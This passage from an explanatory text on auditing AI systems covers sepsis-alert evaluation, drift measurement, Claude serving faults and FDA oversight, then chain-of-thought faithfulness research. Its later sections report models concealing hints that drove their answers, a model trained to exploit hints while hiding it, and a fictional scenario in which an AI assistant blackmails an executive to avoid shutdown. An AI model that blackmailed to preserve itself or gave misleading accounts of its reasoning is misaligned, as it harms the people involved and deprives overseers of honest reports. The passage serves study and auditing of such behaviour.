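| 15:05 | Lactate result arrives | – |
| 15:20 | Patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 14 |

The auditor first has to find out which measurements the model had at 14:40. Hospital databases may file a test result under the time the nurse drew the blood. If the nurse drew it at 14:15, an auditor who reruns the model on the stored record will give it a lactate value that nobody had until 15:05. The decision record therefore needs to include when each value reached the model.

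The doctor had already ordered tests and antibiotics when the alert fired, 40 minutes before the patient met the criteria. A conventional evaluation would still count this as 40 minutes' warning. But the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and the order was the only new entry between the scores of 4 and 9. The auditor can delete it and run the model again. If the score returns to 4, the doctor's own order triggered the alert, so the alert gave the doctor no new information.

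If the alert had come before any treatment, the auditor would still need to know whether someone read it and what they did next. Even a doctor who ordered antibiotics right after reading it might have ordered them ten minutes later without it. The auditor cannot tell from one patient's record whether the alert made a difference, and so needs to compare similar patients treated with and without alerts.

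In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked the timing of treatment in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

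| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria were met and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than chance. It may understate the model's value, because doctors also order lactate tests for other reasons, and excluding later scores leaves the model with less information about each patient. But much of the model's apparent accuracy clearly came from scores it produced after clinicians had begun to act.

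Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different clinical workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to the trade publication Becker's. In one such study, Cull and colleagues found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. They compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis cases from billing codes. If the alert led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even if the same number of people died.

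### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, like Rotterdam's fraud model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. It was trained using a definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original, which is the version the 2021 findings describe.

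*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the second version. It covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's cutoff so that the model flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
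|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, for cases flagged in time | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted, the second version also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. A hospital has to test the model locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, the model would have flagged fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

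The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic says scores are unreliable at that point. At Michigan this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases. An auditor examining a missed case should check whether it belongs to this group before relying on the published accuracy.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston. The software stored its scores without showing them to clinicians, so the alerts could not influence treatment. Among 198,494 visits, the researchers found 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3 (AUROC 0.89), 3,881 under a CDC definition (0.85) and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality rules (0.94). The same model can therefore seem better or worse on the same patients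 depending on the definition of sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they used only scores from before treatment, but under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate order. This is still far better than the 0.47 Kamran and colleagues found for the first version, although the two studies used different hospitals and definitions.

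A model that scores patients every 15 minutes also has many chances to raise a false alarm. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same scores from three hospitals in two ways. When they used one score per hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

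The hourly AUROC was lower than in the other studies, which found 0.75 to 0.86 in similar tests. Tuttle and colleagues used a version not retrained on local patients. They also calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so giving higher scores early in a stay, when sepsis is most common, did not raise the model's result.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one, to spare staff repeated alerts. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later true one. An auditor who finds that no alert reached the nurse should check both the score and the muting rule.

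A warning hours before Sepsis-3 onset may also be less useful than it sounds. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases would, on average, have started antibiotics seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether the second version saves lives.

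### The arrival of COVID-19 and three kinds of drift

A model can also change in usefulness without anyone altering it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first version's alerts as the pandemic began:

| Time relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
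| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported receiving too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show how many of the extra alerts were correct.

An auditor can separate the possible causes by writing the probability of meeting a patient with features *x* and outcome *y* as

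P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here P(x) describes the patients who arrive, and P(y | x) is the chance of sepsis for a patient with given features.

A change in P(x) alone is a change in inputs, also called covariate shift. Hospitals cancelled planned operations in early 2020, which left fewer healthier patients on the wards. If the same 953 patients had triggered alerts in the smaller population three weeks later, the share with an alert would have risen from 9 to 14 per cent. The actual share was 21 per cent, so the loss of other patients cannot explain the whole increase.

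The frequency of the outcome, P(y), can also change. In the pure form of this change, called label shift, patients with sepsis look the same as before but there are more or fewer of them. This affects how many alerts are correct:

share of alerts that are correct = s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

where *s* is the share of sepsis cases the model flags, *c* is the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and *p* is the frequency of sepsis. With the second version's results at Michigan (*s* = 0.60, *c* = 0.83, *p* = 0.041), the answer is 13 per cent. If sepsis became twice as common, it would rise to 24 per cent, although the model would be no better at telling patients apart.

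Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between the inputs x and the outcome y. Before 2020, fever and rapid breathing might have pointed to a bacterial infection. During the pandemic, the same signs more often came from a virus, and hospitals' usual sepsis treatment was not always appropriate for it. These changes can occur together, and counting alerts is not enough to tell them apart.

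### Measuring a change in inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of one numerical feature, such as blood pressure last year and this month. For each value *x*, the auditor works out the share of each sample at or below *x*, written F₁(x) and F₂(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose 50 per cent of patients had low risk scores last year, 30 per cent had medium scores and 20 per cent had high ones. This month the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. At the top of the low band, the cumulative shares are 50 and 40 per cent, so *D* is at least 0.10. For reasonably large samples of *n* and *m* patients from the same population, *D* exceeds

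1.36 × √[(n + m) / (n × m)]

only about 5 per cent of the time. This limit is 0.19 for two samples of 100 patients and 0.06 for two samples of 1,000. A gap of 0.10 is therefore statistically significant in the larger samples but not in the smaller ones. With 100,000 patients in each, the test would flag a gap of 0.01, which may make no difference to anyone's care.

The test assumes independent observations, but a patient's successive scores are similar, and the typical Michigan patient in the 2026 study received 93 scores in one stay. An auditor who treats them as scores from 93 separate patients will find significant drift far too often.

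The population stability index, which lenders commonly use to monitor credit scores, compares the share of cases in each band:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the old share in band *i*, qᵢ is the new one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The example gives:

| Band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
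| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By convention, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one, so 0.063 counts as stable. But if the hospital sends an alert for every high score, it now sends 50% more alerts.

In a real example from the pandemic, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 953 of 10,159 to 1,363 of 6,634. If an auditor divides patients into those with and without an alert, this change gives an index of only 0.10, which barely reaches the lower cut-off.

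The cut-offs are useful for deciding which of several hundred features to look at first. They don't justify a conclusion about accuracy or harm, because the index doesn't measure outcomes. They are also the same for every sample size, although small samples raise the index. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *B* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the sample sizes. With ten bands and 100 patients in each sample, chance alone gives an average of about 0.18, which counts as a moderate change under the customary cut-offs.

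### Drift without error, and error without drift

Drift does not always mean that a model has become less accurate. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, the ages and diagnoses of its patients will change sharply, but the model may still score everyone else as accurately as before. A change of units can produce similar drift and be dangerous. A lactate level of 2 millimoles per litre is about 18 milligrams per decilitre, so a model built for the first unit would treat a normal result reported in the second as extreme. Telling the two situations apart requires looking at the underlying data.

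Errors can also increase while the inputs stay the same. Suppose 1,000 patients a month score above the cutoff and 200 of them have sepsis. A new virus replaces some of the bacterial infections but causes the same symptoms. The model still flags 1,000 patients, but only 100 have sepsis. Every input has the same distribution as before, so the stability index is zero, although the share of correct alerts has fallen from 20% to 10%.

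A model that was inaccurate from the start, perhaps because its training data did not represent the people it later scores, may show no drift. Dutta and colleagues checked the sepsis model's accuracy every week for almost six months and detected no drift, but it still produced many false alarms. At the cutoff that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21 per cent of visits, and only 11 per cent of those involved sepsis.

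### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The direct way to detect such errors is to compare each prediction with what happened. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes prequential testing, in which the hospital records every prediction and checks it as outcomes arrive. This requires timely and correct outcome data, but the data for sepsis are often late and inaccurate.

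Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it in 2026, requires a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction within a window of several days, so nobody can finish labeling a case when the alert appears. If a monitoring program counts unfinished cases as free of sepsis, the most recent alerts will always look less accurate than older ones. The hospital can avoid this by evaluating alerts only for patients whose window has closed.

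A patient with sepsis who receives no culture or antibiotics does not meet the definition, so the patient is never labeled as having sepsis. If the model also gave that patient a low score, the monitoring program counts the score as correct, even though both the model and the staff missed the illness. To find such patients, doctors would have to review a random sample of records, including those of people who triggered no alert.

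Successful treatment can also prevent the outcome the model predicted. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond quickly and prevent sepsis in eight of those 20. The records now show 12 correct alerts instead of 20, and the model appears less accurate because its alerts helped. A model retrained on these records will learn to rate patients like those eight as low risk.

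In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call such treatments "confounding medical interventions" and propose methods from causal inference to deal with them. These methods estimate what would have happened without the treatment, so they depend on the hospital's records of why some patients were treated and others were not.

Alerts can also distort the records in the opposite direction. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert looks correct. In the 2026 study, this could have favoured the second version, because its alerts reached clinicians while the first version ran silently. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

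A hospital could measure both effects by withholding alerts from a small random group of patients and comparing the results, but some of those patients might miss a useful warning. A silent trial before launch avoids this problem, though its results are no longer reliable once clinicians start responding to the alerts.

### Watching the attributions

When outcomes are missing, a hospital can look for a change in the feature attributions, which Mougan Navarro calls "explanation shift". The auditor calculates attributions for old and new patients, then trains a second model to predict from the attributions alone which group a patient belongs to. If the second model's AUROC on fresh cases is about 0.5, it cannot distinguish the groups. A clearly higher value means the features contribute differently to the monitored model's predictions for the new patients.

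Monitoring attributions can work better than checking inputs one at a time. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a fever and 20 per cent have low blood pressure, and the sepsis model adds 30 points when both occur together. If the overlap rises from 4 to 16 per cent of patients while each sign remains equally common, the stability index for each feature is zero. But four times as many patients now have 15 points attributed to fever and 15 to low blood pressure, measured against a patient with neither sign. Attributions also stay the same when an irrelevant input changes, such as when the hospital renumbers its wards and the model doesn't use ward numbers.

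A hospital could detect the first of these changes by monitoring the scores, although the scores alone would not show which features were responsible. Attributions are more useful when two changes cancel out in the total score. They cannot reveal pure concept drift, because the auditor calculates them from the model and its inputs. The new virus in the example changes neither, so the attributions stay the same.

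### Three faults in Claude

A company that runs a language model has even less to check the model's outputs against, because most conversations are not followed by anything like a diagnosis. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explained why its Claude models had given worse answers during August and early September. Users had complained for weeks. The causes were faults in the software that ran the models, not changes to the models' training.

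The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected about 0.8 per cent of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of the model's requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

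In late August, Anthropic introduced two more faults on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A wrong setting sometimes made the model produce very unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. Another change exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the software then sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word.

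Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could still pass. The test results also varied too much to reveal small changes. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different systems, which made the complaints seem inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the faults.

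An average can easily hide such a fault. As a rough calculation, suppose 10 per cent of answers normally fail a test and the fault doubles this to 20 per cent for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.08 per cent. Anthropic would need about a million test answers from before the fault and as many from after it to get a margin of error no larger than the rise. If the fault affects 16 per cent of requests, the rate rises to 11.6 per cent, and about 2,700 answers from each period would be enough. Testing each type of server separately would have made the fault much easier to find.

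Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and replaced the approximate method of choosing words with an exact one. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. These measures address the faults Anthropic found, but a test can still miss a failure that affects only one kind of request.

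The case shows that an auditor needs more than a model's name and version to reproduce an answer. Two users could send the same question to Claude Sonnet 4 and get answers of different quality because different servers handled them. The decision record therefore also needs to include the server configuration, the chip type and the version of the software that ran the model. AI agents need further monitoring because they also take actions.

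### How the FDA monitors medical AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. The law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. FDA guidance from 2022 listed alerts for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as an example of software that remains a device. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026.

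After a device reaches the market, the FDA relies heavily on incident reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, along with certain malfunctions. Incident reporting works better for a broken pump than for a prediction that was too low. If a model misses a patient with sepsis, staff may notice only that the patient got sicker. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan by comparing stored scores with later outcomes.

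The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. This suits a model that the manufacturer retrains regularly, but it does not by itself detect drift in an unchanged model.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how developers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift. The request created no new duties. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had formal plans for this kind of monitoring.

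In a sample plan from *SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, the hospital reviews the model every quarter, both overall and for groups of patients. It retests the model if the frequency of the outcome changes by more than 10 per cent or the AUROC falls below 0.72. If the 10 per cent is relative to the usual number of cases, a hospital that normally has 400 sepsis cases a quarter would see a change that large by chance about once in 20 quarters.

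The first version of Epic's model, with an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, would have failed this plan's accuracy check immediately. The second version would have passed there with an AUROC of 0.82, even though 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. A plan for a sepsis alert should therefore also track how many alerts each nurse receives and how many arrive after treatment has begun.

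## A language model's stated reasons: testing them against its behaviour

Epic's sepsis model gives a nurse only a score, but many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes over several pages. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an audit trail because it sets out one consideration after another and ends in a decision. A survey in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about 25 per cent of papers, and 38 per cent of those on medical AI, presented chains of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

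A language model generates its stated reasoning the same way it generates the rest of its output, by choosing likely next words. Nothing in this process ensures that the reasoning describes the computation behind the answer. It may be true, but an auditor should check it against the model's behaviour. This is a test of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the output.

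Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show what produced the answers. Researchers test whether reasoning leaves out a real cause by planting one in the prompt.

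### The hint test

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added features to the prompt that pushed models toward a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The answers shifted, but the reasoning gave other grounds for them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Their test has four steps:

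1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on general exam and graduate-level science questions, using six kinds of hint. Three suggested that someone else favoured an option, that the model had already chosen it, or that it fitted a visual pattern. The other three revealed an answer through the question's metadata, the grading code or supposed unauthorised access.

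The faithfulness score is the number of cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint, divided by the number in which the answer moved to the hinted option. Some answers would have moved without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the score by

α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) × p]

and cap the result at 1. Here *p* is the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, *q* is the share on which it moves to any other option, and *n* is the number of options.

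Suppose that on 1,000 questions with four options, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 80 move to one of the two remaining options. If random changes are spread evenly across the three other options, about 40 of the 200 moves to the hinted option were also random. α is therefore 0.8. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of the 200 cases, the score is 20 per cent before the correction and 25 per cent after it.

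When the hint is correct, random changes in the model's answer favour the hinted answer, because a second attempt is more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one. *CRoS* (October 2026) avoids this problem by using only wrong hints and questions that the model answers correctly without them. It also uses open-ended questions, so the model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance.

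On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also examined a model trained with rewards for exploiting hints. It came to use them more, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

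### Later models and the choice of judge

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Wrong hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more lenient judge could explain the difference.

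The judge can matter a great deal. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search found that 74.4 per cent were faithful. When a panel of three language models reviewed the cases the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, judging all the cases by itself, arrived at 69.7 per cent. The results varied most for hints that appealed to an expert or to the model's earlier answer:

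| Hint that the answer is C | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes it is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone found C in the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. If a model writes, "The professor says C, but I will work it out myself," then gives a weak argument for C, its response passes the keyword search but may fail the stricter test. Of the 2,034 professor cases, 883 passed the keyword search but failed the stricter test, while only two did the reverse.

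Counting any mention of the hint suits an auditor who wants to know whether a reader could have learned about it, but finding out whether the reasoning gives the real cause calls for a stricter test, that the reasoning depends on the hint. Young did not check either method against human labels, so the study cannot show which judge made fewer mistakes. The choice also affects how models compare, as Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when the panel helped decide and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did.

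Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models, which makes the test less informative because fewer answers change. The test still reveals omissions in recent models, however. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them sometimes followed a simple wrong hint without mentioning it. The rate of such answers, minus the rate at which the model chose the same option without a hint, ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

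An auditor should report how often a model follows hints as well as its faithfulness score, because the score alone can mislead. A model that follows hints on 50 of 100 questions and fails to mention 10 of them in its explanations scores 80 per cent. Another that follows 10 and fails to mention nine scores 10 per cent, although it gave fewer misleading explanations. In Dhoot's tests, Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but GPT-5.5 left out the largest share of the hints it followed.

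Providers of closed models often release only a summary of the reasoning. If the hint is missing from the summary, an outsider cannot tell whether it was also missing from the full text.

### What an omission leaves open

Suppose a bank uses a language model to recommend whether to grant loans. One file contains a note from the branch manager: "I expect this to be a refusal." The model recommends refusal, and its reasoning cites the applicant's nine months in her current job. An auditor runs the file 100 times with the note and 100 times without it:

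| | Refusals | Refusals whose reasoning mentions the note |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 70 | 14 |
| Without the note | 10 | – |

The note is the only difference between the two versions, so it raised the refusal rate. Ignoring sampling error, at least 60 of the 70 refusals depended on it. The reasoning mentions the note in only 14 refusals, so at least 46 depended on the note but had reasoning that didn't mention it.

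This does not show that the model was hiding the note's influence. The note may have determined the answer directly, and the model may have added the short employment as a justification. Or the note may have made the model give more weight to the short employment, in which case the reasoning describes a real part of the process but omits the note's effect on it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out such hints because sentences in a chain of thought usually help the model reach an answer, and a sentence about the hint may not.

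In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the chains that the hint test classed as unfaithful counted as faithful on other tests. The models also mentioned the hint more often when they were allowed to generate more text, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

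The distinction matters more for judging the model than for judging the decision. A loan officer who reads about the nine months but not the manager's note will misunderstand the refusal either way. Text generated later cannot correct the explanation the loan officer read at the time.

Young offers more direct evidence of concealment. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young infers that models suppress the information, but a final answer may be too short to give any reasons. Researchers could test this by counting how often the final answers included other reasons. Either way, an organisation that stores only the final answer will lose much of the evidence, so the decision record should include the reasoning.

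*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) turns the hint test into a safeguard. If the explanation does not credit the hint, the software removes the hint and prompts the model again. At the bank, the software would delete the manager's note whenever the reasoning did not mention it. The paper proves that such a system gets a perfect faithfulness score if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and a second model correctly identifies which explanations credit the hint. The safeguard suits a separate note better than an attribute such as sex, which many details in a file can reveal.

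### Resampling one sentence

An auditor can test the reasoning itself by cutting it off just before one sentence and having the model write a different sentence, then continue to a new answer. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations for each sentence. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then measured the difference between the two sets of answers:

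importance = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer *a* when the sentence is replaced, and q(a) is the share when it is kept. In the bank example, suppose the model refuses the loan in 80 per cent of runs that keep the sentence about nine months and in 50 per cent of runs that replace it. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A sentence with no effect has an importance of 0.

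The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step usually affected the answer more than sentences in which it calculated.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It began by counting four digits for each of the five sixes, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first six is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell from the sixth sentence of its reasoning to the twelfth. It rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model started converting the number to decimal. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed this turning point because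 the model had not yet done the conversion.

Resampling takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each point would require about 14,400 runs for one solution. Even 100 runs on each side of a comparison can leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for the difference. An auditor who tests 144 sentences at the usual 5 per cent level should also expect about seven false positives. It makes sense to choose a few sentences to test in advance, such as the stated reason for a refusal.

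### Stated motives and unmentioned influences

Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning once may not be enough, because the model can make the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling the reasoning until the idea did not reappear. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant sometimes blackmails an executive after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

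The reasoning sometimes included sentences about the assistant's survival, which seem to explain the blackmail. The researchers removed these sentences in 20 blackmail cases from each of four models, which usually took only one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the outcome, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. These results are good evidence that the survival sentences did not drive the decision, but the threat of shutdown could still have influenced the model without them. An auditor could test this by removing the threat from the emails and running the scenario again.

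The replacement sentences should come from the model being tested. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten objections to blackmail, the model often ignored them, and the blackmail rate changed little. Objections the model generated in the same context had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An auditor who inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no influence on the decision.

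The researchers also used resampling on 40 examples in which a model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first part of the original reasoning and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had therefore influenced many small steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

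In the 40 examples, much of the biasing feature's influence on the answer passed through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava also found that unmentioned hints can change an answer through the reasoning. These findings weaken one reading of Turpin and colleagues' results, that the feature bypasses the written reasoning. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes their method as roughly holding the reasoning constant while a biasing feature changes the answer, which would suggest that reading.

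The bank's auditor could run the same test by deleting the manager's note and keeping the reasoning. If the model still refuses in about 70 per cent of runs, the note influenced the decision through the reasoning. If refusals fall to 10 per cent, the reasoning had little effect on the decision.

Hiring decisions show a similar pattern. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assess eight résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study under different names. The model's reasoning almost never gave race or sex as a factor, but the names changed how often the reasoning included sentences that affected the decision. For instance, statements that a candidate was overqualified tended to lead to rejection. On average, differences in these sentences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This estimate is less certain than the resampling results because it comes from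 a regression, which would count a sentence as part of the cause even if it reflected a decision the model was already likely to make.

### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can look for causes that the text leaves out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using attribution graphs. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, built from features that respond to recognisable ideas, such as Texas. An attribution graph shows which features were active for a given prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the next word.

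In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Because this path came from the substitute model, the researchers tested it by changing the original model's internal activity. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which supports the claim that it had used the state as an intermediate step.

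The researchers also examined a case similar to the hint test. The prompt asked for the cosine of 23423, multiplied by five and rounded down, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The real cosine is about 0.76 if the number is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. The graph of the model's internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8, which the hint test could not have shown.

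Most of a model's computation remains unexplained. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even a successful graph omits whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, and does not explain why the model attended to some words rather than others. Each graph also covers only one output token (a word or part of a word), while the solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. A person may need hours to understand the graph for one short prompt.

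An auditor can therefore use a successful intervention as evidence that an influence contributed to an output. If an influence does not appear in the graph, that is only weak evidence that it played no part.

Simpler internal tests also have limits. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model from using one sentence while it processed later ones, and measured how its predictions changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, partly because the two methods measure somewhat different effects.

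### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

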